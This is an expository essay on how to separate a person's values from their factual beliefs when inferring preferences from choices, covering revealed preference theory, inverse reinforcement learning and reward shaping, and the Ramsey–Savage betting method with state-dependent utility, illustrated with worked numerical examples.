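# Separating values from factual beliefs when predicting a person's choices

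## What goes into a choice, and what would it mean to define values by prediction?

Separating values from beliefs means using a person's choices or other evidence to work out how much of what they did came from what they want and how much from what they believe to be true. Someone who carries an umbrella every day may hate getting wet, or may expect more rain than falls. Economists face this problem when they ask whether a new tax would leave people better off, and psychologists face it when they study how people infer one another's goals. Engineers face it when they try to build machines that learn goals from human behaviour. Much of the mathematics comes from decision theory, the formal study of rational choice.

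According to the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, economists regard an action as the product of physical constraints, beliefs and preferences. The constraints determine which options a person has. The person's choice among them depends on their values, beliefs and reasoning. Values are what the person cares about or wants for its own sake, whatever they take the facts to be. Beliefs are what they take to be true or likely, including what they expect their actions to cause. Reasoning takes them from values and beliefs to a choice, and it can go wrong.

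Preferences need separate treatment because they usually mix values with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". In its example, a person prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks if they want to make a fire, and the reverse if they want to build a shelter. One could add that the preference also depends on whether they think the wood is dry. A preference between goods therefore includes beliefs about what the goods will do.

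### Ann and Ben

Suppose a shop sells bottled water that everyone knows is clean. A buyer believes there is a probability p that the tap water at home is contaminated, and would pay up to L to avoid drinking water that was certain to be contaminated. Drinking from the tap then carries an expected loss of p times L, so a buyer who weighs the odds correctly will pay up to pL for the bottle.

Ann thinks contamination is unlikely (p = 0.02) but would mind it a lot (L = 100). Ben thinks it is ten times as likely (p = 0.2) but would mind it a tenth as much (L = 10). Both will pay up to 2, so there is no price at which one buys and the other refuses. Infinitely many other possible buyers would make the same choices, such as one who is certain the water is contaminated and puts the loss at 2.

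A person's reasoning can also affect their choices. A buyer with Ann's p of 0.02 and Ben's L of 10 should pay no more than 0.20. But if this buyer habitually treats small risks as ten times larger than they believe them to be, they will pay up to 2, like Ann and Ben. The shop could not tell from its records whether the cause was this mistake, Ann's dread or Ben's pessimism.

### Policies, rewards and planners

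Economics and machine learning describe such cases in nearly the same language, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) presents the two descriptions side by side. The person is in some state s, takes an action a, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A policy gives the probability π(a | s) that the person takes action a in each state s. In Ann's policy, π(buy | price) is 1 for prices up to 2 and 0 for higher prices.

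A reward function R(s, a) is a numerical stand-in for values that scores states and actions. A perfectly rational person follows the policy that makes the expected total of rewards as large as possible,

E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The expectation is where beliefs enter, since the person has to work it out from their own estimate of what each action will lead to. When the numbers score outcomes instead of steps, the usual name is a utility function, U. For Ann, buying the bottle has a utility of minus the price, drinking clean tap water has a utility of 0, and drinking contaminated water has a utility of −100.

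The planner is the process that turns values into choices. In the broad sense it includes the person's beliefs, so that π = plan(R). In the narrow sense it covers only their reasoning, and the beliefs b go in separately: π = plan(R, b). Perfect maximisation is one planner among many. Machine-learning researchers more often assume a noisy one, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give as

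P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

The probability of a choice c rises with its expected utility, and β sets how strongly. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. If the bottle costs 1, Ann's expected utility is 1 higher from buying it than from drinking tap water, so with β = 1 she buys it about 73% of the time. Ben does too if his β is the same. This kind of noise doesn't help tell them apart, because the formula depends on p and L only through their product.

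A decomposition of a policy is a planner and a reward function that together reproduce it. Ann's policy has at least two. One combines a planner (in the broad sense) that sets p at 0.02 with a reward function that sets the loss at 100, and the other is Ben's pair. The two models predict exactly the same purchases, so they are observationally equivalent for purchase data. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, a post about a person bidding for chocolate, gives six pairings of a planner with a reward function that all generate the same policy. Some attribute a quirk in the bidding to bias, and others attribute it to a real difference in enjoyment.

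A quantity θ is identifiable if unlimited data of a stated kind would determine it uniquely, up to harmless changes of scale. In symbols, data(θ) = data(θ′) only if θ and θ′ differ by such a change. Doubling every number in a reward function is harmless because it changes no comparison between options. The difference between Ann's 100 and Ben's 10 is not a harmless change of scale, because both losses are in the same money as the price, which fixes the scale. Purchases at every price identify the product pL, but not p or L separately.

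These definitions take the list of states as given, which may hide some of a person's values. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha has disavowed the dietary laws but still starts planning lunch by asking "meat or dairy?" rather than, say, "spicy or mild?". Aronowitz holds that some of a person's caring lies in how they divide up the possibilities, which most models treat as part of the person's beliefs. If that is right, values and beliefs may not be fully distinct even within the person, whatever an observer can find out. The case of Ann and Ben is simpler because p and L are distinct in each of their heads, and the only difficulty is for an observer to separate them.

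### Predicting a choice, explaining it, and choosing for someone

A shopkeeper deciding how many bottles to stock needs to know only Ann's and Ben's policies. Learning a policy from examples requires no view about why people act as they do. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning, and Rawat and Rust compare it to reduced-form econometrics, which summarises behaviour without inferring preferences.

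Explaining the purchases takes more, because Ann and Ben bought for different reasons. Structural econometrics attempts to do this, as does its machine-learning counterpart, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Explanations are useful partly because they can help predict choices in circumstances for which nobody has data. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past behaviour gave little evidence of what a lower one would do, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car owners wanted and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. They could not have reached the finding about welfare from a summary of behaviour alone.

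Acting on someone's behalf is the most demanding case. Suppose a friend who shops for both Ann and Ben wants to serve their values and knows that the true risk of contamination is 0.02. At that risk, a bottle saves Ann an expected loss of 2 and Ben only 0.20, so at a price of 1 the friend should buy one for Ann but not for Ben. If the true risk is 0.2, the bottle is worth 20 to Ann and 2 to Ben. At a price of 5, the friend should buy one for Ann, even though she would have refused it herself. A perfect record of what each would have bought would not help, because the friend needs to know L separately from p.

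The friend treats beliefs and values differently, overriding the first and deferring to the second. The 2009 essay *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* points out that most people do the same, since beliefs seem open to being right or wrong in a way that values are not, or at least to a greater degree. The essay's main example is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what an idealised humanity would prefer, in part by replacing humanity's wrong beliefs with right ones while treating its values with much more respect. Doing this requires being able to tell beliefs and values apart.

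### Preference as whatever choice reveals

The idea of inferring what people want from what they do is much older than machine learning. Nineteenth-century economists mostly explained choices by the pleasure that people expected from them. Nobody could measure that pleasure, and in the early twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto argued for using only people's rankings of their options. Paul Samuelson, in a 1938 article in *Economica*, thought that even the rankings were suspect. Explaining a purchase by its utility is circular (she bought it because she wanted it, and we know she wanted it because she bought it), and if introspection is no evidence about utility, it is no evidence about rankings either. Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the first is revealed preferred to the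 second. Ten years later Samuelson wrote of the "individual guinea-pig" whose market behaviour reveals a pattern of preference, if the pattern is consistent. Hendrik Houthakker then showed what consistency requires, a result summarised in the encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference*. If no chain of choices contradicts an earlier choice, some ranking of the baskets accounts for everything the shopper does, and with a further assumption of continuity, so does a utility function.

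The approach was influential, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not followed Samuelson in giving up mental states. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, finds that the name covers a family of sharply different theories. Philosophers still argue over the radical version. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold that preferences and beliefs are real but not directly observable, like electrons, and that economics does best when it treats them that way. Thoma (2021), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies to the common complaint that the theory tacitly relies on beliefs. Thoma concedes only that the theorist must say something about the agent's mind to describe the agent's options. Applied to the bottles, Samuelson's method gives Ann and Ben the same preference,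 which is correct as a statement about bottles and money but provides no information about L.

### Values as what a predictor needs

A more recent idea keeps Samuelson's insistence on what can be observed but asks for much more than market purchases. Put precisely, it says that a person's values are the least information about that person which, together with a description of the options and the condition, is enough to predict their preferences in every condition of a stated range. A condition here means the circumstances of a choice other than the options, such as the information given, the time to think or the wording. As a formula, V is the shortest description for which

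P(y | x, c, V) = P(y | x, c, the person)

holds for all options x and conditions c in the range, where y is what the person prefers. Once V is known, knowing anything else about the person would not improve the prediction.

Defining values by prediction is appealing partly because there are few rival definitions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most of them never define values and use "preferences" instead. The definition also fits how people ordinarily talk. The survey article *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) observes that knowing someone's values feels like knowing what they will do across situations. It also warns that the link is weaker than people suppose, because values affect behaviour when a situation brings them to mind. This is a good reason for the definition's clause about conditions, since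 a definition based on only one setting would mistake the effects of the setting for the person's values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of AI research that treats preferences as stable, stored and merely revealed by choice.

The definition's greatest attraction is that it can be tested without introspection. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a working version. In its system, one language model reads some of a person's ratings, of opinions or moral judgments for example, and writes a short description of the values behind them. A second model uses the description to predict the person's other ratings. The description is scored by how much it reduces the second model's average prediction error (measured in log loss) compared with knowing nothing about the person. On the four large datasets, the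 best descriptions kept over 70% of the usable information in the ratings the first model read. They also usually predicted better than demographic facts, except in a survey of American opinion where political affiliation was highly predictive.

Values can also be defined without relying on prediction. The essay *A case for AI alignment being difficult* assumes that the human brain contains something like one or more maximisers of expected utility, and takes human values to be what those maximisers pursue. This gives values a definite location and would separate them from beliefs by construction. But nobody can yet check this definition against a brain, whereas anyone with held-out ratings can check a value profile.

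The scoring does not distinguish between sentences about what a person cares about and sentences about what the person thinks is true, so "dreads illness" and "distrusts the water company" could both improve a profile's score. If only the price ever varies, the shortest sufficient description of Ann and Ben is the single number 2, and by the definition their values are the same. A wider range of conditions, in which their preferences differed, would require a longer description. Would that description divide into L and p, and would the definition give any reason to call only L a value?

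## How much can choices reveal when the person's beliefs and reasoning are known?

If the shop knew that Ann weighs the odds correctly and puts the risk of contamination at 0.02, it could divide the highest price she would pay by that risk and find that L is 2/0.02 = 100. This is simple because buying a bottle is a single choice with a single consequence. Many other choices, such as taking a course or moving to another town, matter mostly for what they make possible later. A person may choose such an action because they enjoy it or because of what it makes possible, and an observer can have trouble telling which, even if they fully know what the person believes and how they reason.

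### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such choices is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, actions, reward function R and discount factor γ already introduced, together with the probability T(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the person got there. For now, the observer knows T and γ, and knows that the person believes T too. (If the person had false beliefs that the observer knew about, the observer could simply use those in place of T.)

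The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the most that the person can expect to gain from s′ onwards. A perfectly rational person always takes an action with the highest Q.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. When rewards depend only on the state, their condition, as Amin and Singh (2016) restate it in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is

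(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward in each state, and P_π and P_a are tables of the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total reward from following the policy from each starting state. So the condition requires the policy's action in every state to lead somewhere at least as good as any other action would.

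If the reward function R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for every policy. Someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so anything they do is optimal. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives a definite answer, but it provides no evidence that the chosen reward function is the true one.

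### Two reward functions for the same behaviour

Suppose there are only two states, A and B. In each, the person can stay or move to the other, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Staying in B gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. Staying in B for good is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Moving there from A is worth 1, because the rewards start a step later, and waiting in A for one step before moving is worth 0.5. A rational person therefore moves from A to B and stays there.

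If a person always chooses the best action, their choices show which action is best but not by how much. For example, the person would still stay in B if leaving it carried any reward below 1.5. Noisy choices are more informative. In the softmax model, how often a person picks one action over another depends on the difference between the two actions' values, so an observer who knows β can calculate that difference. Noisy choices also rule out the zero reward function, under which the person would choose at random.

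Even the exact gaps leave the reward function open. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Over time, nearly all of the additions cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next step, once discounted, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the first step's γΦ(s₁), and later steps continue the pattern. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the person started. The expected total of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. A noisy chooser's policy also stays the same, because the gaps between action values don't change.

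This is called reward shaping, after the practice of giving a learning machine extra rewards to guide it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other changes guaranteed to do so are multiplying rewards by a positive number and adding a constant.

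In the example, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4. The rewards and action values for a perfectly rational person are then:

| Action | Original reward | Original value | Shaped reward | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Move from A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Move from B | 0 | 0.5 | −4 | −3.5 |

Under both reward functions, moving beats staying by 0.5 in A, and staying beats moving by 1.5 in B, but the two functions describe quite different people. Under the original rewards, the person likes being in B. Under the shaped rewards, the person enjoys setting off from A, dislikes being in B, and dislikes leaving B even more. The difference would matter to a friend deciding where to drop this person off, because starting in A is worth 1 under both functions, while starting in B is worth 2 under the original rewards and −2 under the shaped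 ones.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how many such alternatives there are for a noisy chooser. In their version of the softmax model, log π(a | s) = β(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Rearranging this gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

For any state values v, exactly one reward function yields both those values and the observed policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent probabilities because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. The example has two unknowns, one of which is only a harmless constant added to every reward.

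### When moving fails

Now suppose "move" stops working in A, and the person knows they will stay in A whatever they do. Under the original rewards, they are indifferent, since both actions have a reward of 0 and lead to the same place. Under the shaped rewards, trying to move still has a reward of 2, so they strictly prefer it (its value is 4, against 2 for staying). An observer who had chosen the wrong reward function would have predicted every choice correctly until "move" stopped working, and would then have predicted the person's preference incorrectly.

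The mistake arises because the shaped reward is given for the attempt to move. Ng, Harada and Russell instead made the extra reward depend on the state the person reaches, as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), without taking an expectation over s′. When moving fails, s′ is A and the extra reward is 0, so the person would be indifferent after all. Cao and colleagues point out that this kind of shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment. As long as setting off always leads to arriving, the observer in the example cannot tell from behaviour which of the two the person values.

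Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can leave the reward function so ambiguous that what an observer learns about it may not apply under a different set.

### Adding a second environment

The fault also helps the observer infer the rewards. While it lasts, both actions in A lead back to A, so the future is the same either way, and the observer can infer the difference in immediate rewards from how often a noisy chooser takes each action. Before the fault, the gap between the two actions was this difference plus γ(V(B) − V(A)). Subtracting the reward difference from that gap and dividing by γ gives V(B) − V(A), and the formula of Cao and colleagues then gives all four rewards, up to a constant.

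Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to identify the reward function whenever they differ in the right way. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails if shaping the reward function with one Φ in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same rewards. That would be a coincidence if the actions' effects vary enough, because the two Φs have only 2n values between them and must satisfy nk equations.

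Two discount factors can also be enough. Someone with γ = 0 would ignore the future, so their choices would reveal their immediate rewards directly. In A they would be indifferent under the original rewards but would move under the shaped ones. But an observer can rarely change how patient a person is. More realistically, the observer would compare two people of different patience and assume that they have the same values, which is a strong assumption when those values are what the observer is trying to infer.

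Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can design the environments. They distinguish ambiguity that a further experiment could remove from ambiguity that is only about representation, like the choice between dollars and cents. For perfectly rational people, they also have to set aside the zero reward function, which no number of experiments can rule out. Their procedure first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs of states. For every other state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the person is nearly indifferent. Each experiment tests many states at once, so about 30 experiments can place a thousand states on a scale from 0 to 1 to within a thousandth.

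This requires the power to send the person from any state to any other with any probability, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. They also simulated an experimenter who could only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. With a single maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried gave reward estimates with an average error of more than 5 on the least accurate square.

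### What economists fix in advance

Economists can rarely redesign the environment, so they usually add assumptions instead. They describe repeated choice among a few options with dynamic discrete choice models, in which they attribute the apparent randomness of choices to temporary influences on the person that they cannot see. Machine-learning researchers attribute it to a taste for varied behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard versions of the two models are the same, so no record of states and actions could tell them apart.

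In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) assume that people's beliefs match the true transition probabilities. They show that, even then, choices determine a person's utilities only after the economist has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the unseen influences, and the person's present and future utility from one reference option. If the economist fixes any of these differently, other utilities will fit the same data equally well.

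The two-state example shows why the discount factor has to be on the list. Someone with γ = 0 would behave like the original person if their immediate rewards equalled the original person's action values, which are 0.5 for staying in A, 1 for moving from A, 2 for staying in B and 0.5 for leaving B. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish a person who plans ahead from one who never does but has different tastes.

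Kang calls fixing the reference option's reward "a normalization, not a restriction", since it rules out no pattern of behaviour. That is true while the environment stays the same, but the choice of reference affects predictions once the environment changes. If an economist sets the reward for moving to 0 in both states, they recover the example's original rewards. If they set the reward for staying to 0 instead, they get a reward of 1 for moving from A and −2 for moving from B. These rewards fit the behaviour just as well, but they wrongly predict that the person will keep trying to move after the fault. The method is more reliable when the economist knows the reference reward independently.

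### Work from 2025 and 2026

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method, is designed to learn the reward and the shaping term separately. Kang shows that it succeeds only if the reward depends on the state alone, every action's outcome is certain, the data cover a suitably connected set of states, and training reaches an exact optimum. The two-state example violates the first condition because the reward in B depends on whether the person stays.

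If a person's values change over time, there is more to infer and their choices are more ambiguous. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) deals with this by looking for an explanation of the choices in which the rewards change as few times as possible, and gives a fast algorithm that is guaranteed to find one. This approach is sensible if values are stable, but otherwise it will make them look more stable than they are.

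*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that the observer knows exactly how people plan. The observer needs only a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method finds every reward function that is consistent with everyone's limits, so adding people can only narrow the set. If the people vary enough, the set can come close to the one that a perfect chooser would have given, even if nobody in the data is close to perfect. However, a constant reward still fits, and somebody has to supply the limits, which are stated in terms of the unknown reward.

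More data of the same kind makes estimates more precise but does not remove the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed sequences of choices, so four times as many sequences roughly halve the error. But their measure of error includes only differences that show up in behaviour, so a reward function that differs from the true one only by shaping would have zero error.

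These ambiguities are mild compared with those that arise when the observer must also infer the person's beliefs or allow for bad reasoning. Shaping leaves one unknown number for each state, and observing the person in a well-chosen second environment can determine these numbers up to a harmless constant. Shaping also doesn't change which action is best in the original environment, which is often all the observer needs to know. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Its users drive on much the same roads as the travellers in the data, so confusing a reward function with a shaped version of it would do little harm.

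The remedies depend on knowing what the person believes. If the person in A has not noticed that moving no longer works, they will keep trying under either reward function. An observer who assumes they have noticed will then conclude that they enjoy setting off.

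## Why can different beliefs and values lead a rational person to the same choices?

When an observer doesn't know what a person believes, even a rational choice can have opposite explanations. Suppose a poker player holds four tens in the last round, and only one pair of cards in her opponent's hand could beat her. He has raised confidently, and she can only call or fold. If she wants to win money and thinks he probably lacks that pair, she will call. But if she hopes to take him home and thinks winning would put him in a good mood, she wants to lose, so she will call if she thinks he has the pair. Folding is just as ambiguous, since she may want money and fear he has the pair, or want to lose and doubt that he has it.

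Her earlier play may not settle the matter, because she could have played to win until now so that he would enjoy beating a strong player. But other choices might reveal her motive, such as whether she plays to win against someone who doesn't attract her. A second kind of ambiguity is harder to remove because it affects every bet anyone could offer.

### The rescaling identity

Let a state s now be one way the facts might be, such as the tap water being contaminated or clean, and suppose the person has no influence over which state is true. An option x gives an outcome x(s) in each state. The person assigns a probability p(s) to each state and a utility u(s, x(s)) to each outcome, which may depend on the state. A rational person ranks options by their expected utility, summed over the states:

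Σ p(s)u(s, x(s)).

Now take any positive number λ(s) for each state, and change the beliefs and the utilities together:

p′(s) = λ(s)p(s)/Z and u′(s, x) = u(s, x)/λ(s),

where Z is the sum of λ(s)p(s) over all states. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When the new probability multiplies the new utility, λ(s) cancels in every state, which leaves

Σ p′(s)u′(s, x(s)) = (1/Z) Σ p(s)u(s, x(s)).

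Because Z is the same for every option, a person with the new beliefs and utilities ranks the options exactly as the original person does.

Setting λ(s) = p′(s)/p(s) turns the beliefs p into any other beliefs p′ that treat the same states as possible. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, concludes that rankings of bets support only one safe inference about beliefs, which is that a person who cares what a bet pays in some event thinks the event is possible. The rankings don't show whether the person hopes for the event or dreads it, because adding a constant to every utility in one state also leaves the rankings unchanged.

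Ann and Ben would pay the same for a bottle of water, but we could tell them apart with a bet because, for each of them, money is worth the same whether or not the tap water is contaminated. They are therefore not an example of this identity.

### How Ramsey and Savage read beliefs from bets

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed in the 1920s to measure the strength of a belief by how far a person would act on it. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, sets out the reasoning for a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise. If P is the person's probability for the event, the utility of the bet is

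U(bet) = P·U(1) + (1 − P)·U(0),

and rearranging gives

P = (U(bet) − U(0)) / (U(1) − U(0)).

Suppose a bet pays 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. If its utility to a person is two thirds of the way from the utility of 0 to the utility of 1, that person assigns a probability of two thirds to winning.

The formula requires utilities, which Ramsey had to measure without knowing the person's beliefs. The first step is to find an event that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, and for which they don't mind which side of a bet they take. This implies that they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. If they are indifferent between a sure prize and a bet on this event that pays one of two other prizes, the utility of the sure prize is halfway between the utilities of the other two. Repeating this comparison with different prizes produces a full utility scale.

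Ann will pay 0.02 for a ticket that pays 1 if the tap water is contaminated, and Ben will pay 0.2. Dividing the 2 that each would pay for a bottle by these ticket prices gives losses of 100 for Ann and 10 for Ben, which are correct. Together, the two purchases seem to have separated their beliefs from their values.

The statistician Leonard Savage generalized this approach in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). To find out which of two events a person thinks more likely, Savage's observer offers the same prize for either event and sees which one the person bets on. This method relies on his third and fourth postulates. The third requires the person to rank prizes the same way whatever the facts turn out to be. The fourth requires that the size of the prize not affect which event they would rather bet on. Together with the other postulates, these guarantee that some probabilities p(s)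 and some utility function u(x) that doesn't depend on s reproduce all the person's choices. No other probabilities can do so unless the utility function depends on s.

With that restriction, an investor's purchases at different prices can reveal what they believe about future returns and income. *The identification of beliefs from asset demand* (Kubler and Polemarchakis, 2015) shows when this is possible. One exception is an investor with logarithmic utility, no future income and only one risky asset to buy, who will put the same share of their wealth into that asset whatever they believe about its returns.

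### A third buyer

Cleo agrees with Ann that the probability of contamination is 0.02. But if the water is contaminated, she expects to miss work and run short of money, so each unit of money would be worth 12.25 times as much to her as it would otherwise. Drinking contaminated water would be a loss of 122.5 for her on the same scale.

Cleo pays for a ticket or a bottle whether or not the water is contaminated, so each unit she spends has an expected worth of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 12.25 = 1.225. The ticket has an expected worth of 0.02 × 12.25 = 0.245, so she will pay up to 0.245/1.225 = 0.2 for it. The bottle saves her an expected loss of 0.02 × 122.5 = 2.45, so she will pay up to 2.45/1.225 = 2 for it, and both prices are the same as Ben's.

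| Buyer | Probability of contamination | Worth of money if contaminated | Loss from drinking | Pays for ticket | Pays for bottle | Should pay for bottle if the true risk is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.02 | 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Cleo | 0.02 | 12.25 | 122.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |

With λ set to 12.25 for contaminated water and 1 for clean water, the identity converts Cleo's probability and loss into Ben's, raising the probability to 0.2 and cutting the loss to 10. The two would therefore make the same choice on any further bet about the water. But a friend who knows that the true risk is 0.02 should buy a bottle at a price of 1 for Cleo and not for Ben.

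Giving Ben and Cleo new evidence would not necessarily help. Suppose a test kit gives a warning 90% of the time when water is contaminated and 10% of the time when it is clean. A warning multiplies both buyers' odds of contamination by nine, so Ben's odds are still 12.25 times Cleo's. Each would now pay about 0.69 for the ticket and 6.9 for a bottle.

Researchers often pay people for accurate forecasts to try to learn what they believe. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, shows that such payments are a form of bet. Under the quadratic scoring rule, which deducts more money the further a forecast is from the truth, Cleo would do best to report a probability of 0.2. She would exaggerate the risk tenfold because the higher report would pay her more in the state where she would need money most.

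### What Savage's postulates can detect

Economists call Cleo's case state-dependent utility, because what money is worth to her depends on the facts. The standard example, sketched in the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987), is about a Mr Smith whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli makes Mr Smith a surgeon, so that his opinion of her chances is informed, and considers four ways her death might change what money is worth to him. If she lives, an amount x has a utility of x.

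First, suppose that her death would make him cautious, so that a prize of x would then be worth √x to him, and that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet either on her death or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. With 100 at stake, he prefers to bet on the event, which is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, while the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. With 9 at stake, he prefers the bet on her death, by 1.5 to 0.9. His choices imply contradictory rankings of which is likelier, which violates Savage's fourth postulate.

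If her death would instead turn him into an ascetic who finds money a burden, he would prefer no bet to one that pays if she dies. Taken literally, his choices mean he thinks her death less likely than an impossible event. His preference violates the third postulate but, as Baccelli proves, not the fourth.

In these two cases, the observer can tell from the choices that something is wrong. But if her death would leave him so devastated that money meant nothing to him, his choices would satisfy every postulate, as Cleo's do, and the observer would see nothing wrong. He would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out if she dies, so an observer using Savage's method would conclude that he was certain she would live. His choices would also satisfy every postulate if he would enjoy money only half as much after her death. He would then bet as if her chance of survival were two thirds when he thought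 it was a half.

Savage's postulates therefore test whether a person's choices are compatible with a state-independent utility function, not whether the person has one. Tsakas thinks economists often confuse the two. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that assuming state-independence to separate probabilities from utilities causes a substantial loss of generality.

Savage's answer was to describe the prizes more fully. On this view, Mr Smith is choosing between outcomes such as "50 and my wife has died", rather than between sums of money. This is plausible, especially if values are what a person wants for its own sake, because few people want money that way. Cleo could say that she cares about health and a decent standard of living, and that her values are the same whatever is in the water. A fully described outcome may always be worth the same, but Savage's method requires every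 prize to be available in every state, and nobody can give Mr Smith "50 and my wife has died" in a state where she lives. The observer can offer money in every state, but can't assume that it is always worth the same. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, adding, as Tsakas reports, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Choices that affect the facts

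In their survey of this literature, Drèze and Rustichini confirm that a person's choices are not enough to identify their beliefs when the person cannot influence the facts. Jacques Drèze had recognized in 1961 that this changes when the person can influence them.

Suppose Cleo can cut her risk from 0.02 to 0.01 by flushing her pipes, at no cost. The identity divides the value of every option by Z, which preserves how the options compare only if Z is the same for all of them. Z is 1.225 without flushing and 0.99 + 0.01 × 12.25 = 1.1125 with it. Cleo's choices between plans that include flushing and plans that don't will therefore no longer all match those of someone for whom money is worth the same in both states.

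In general, λ leaves the rankings intact only if the sum of λ(s)p(s) is the same for every set of probabilities the person can bring about. With two states, if the person can bring about two different sets, λ(s) must be the same in both states, and then the rescaling changes nothing. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, proves a version of this for any finite number of states, provided the person can bring about as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. Linear independence means that none of these sets is a weighted sum of the others.

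This way of identifying beliefs has several limitations. The proof assumes that influencing the facts takes no effort, or the same effort however the person does it. Influence can also make bets harder to interpret, since an archer who stands to win 100 by missing the target may miss on purpose. In separate work on this approach, Baccelli argues that influence is not always enough to identify beliefs. The method also does not work for Mr Smith, who has no influence over the operation, or for an economist whose forecast of a recession will not affect whether it happens.

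The same reasoning explains why mistaking Cleo for Ben could harm an employer. An employer who wants a worker to take precautions has to predict how the worker will respond to a reward for preventing an accident. Grant and Karni (2002) show in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* that an employer who relies on the beliefs and utilities that Savage's method yields may write a contract that leads the worker to act against the employer's interests.

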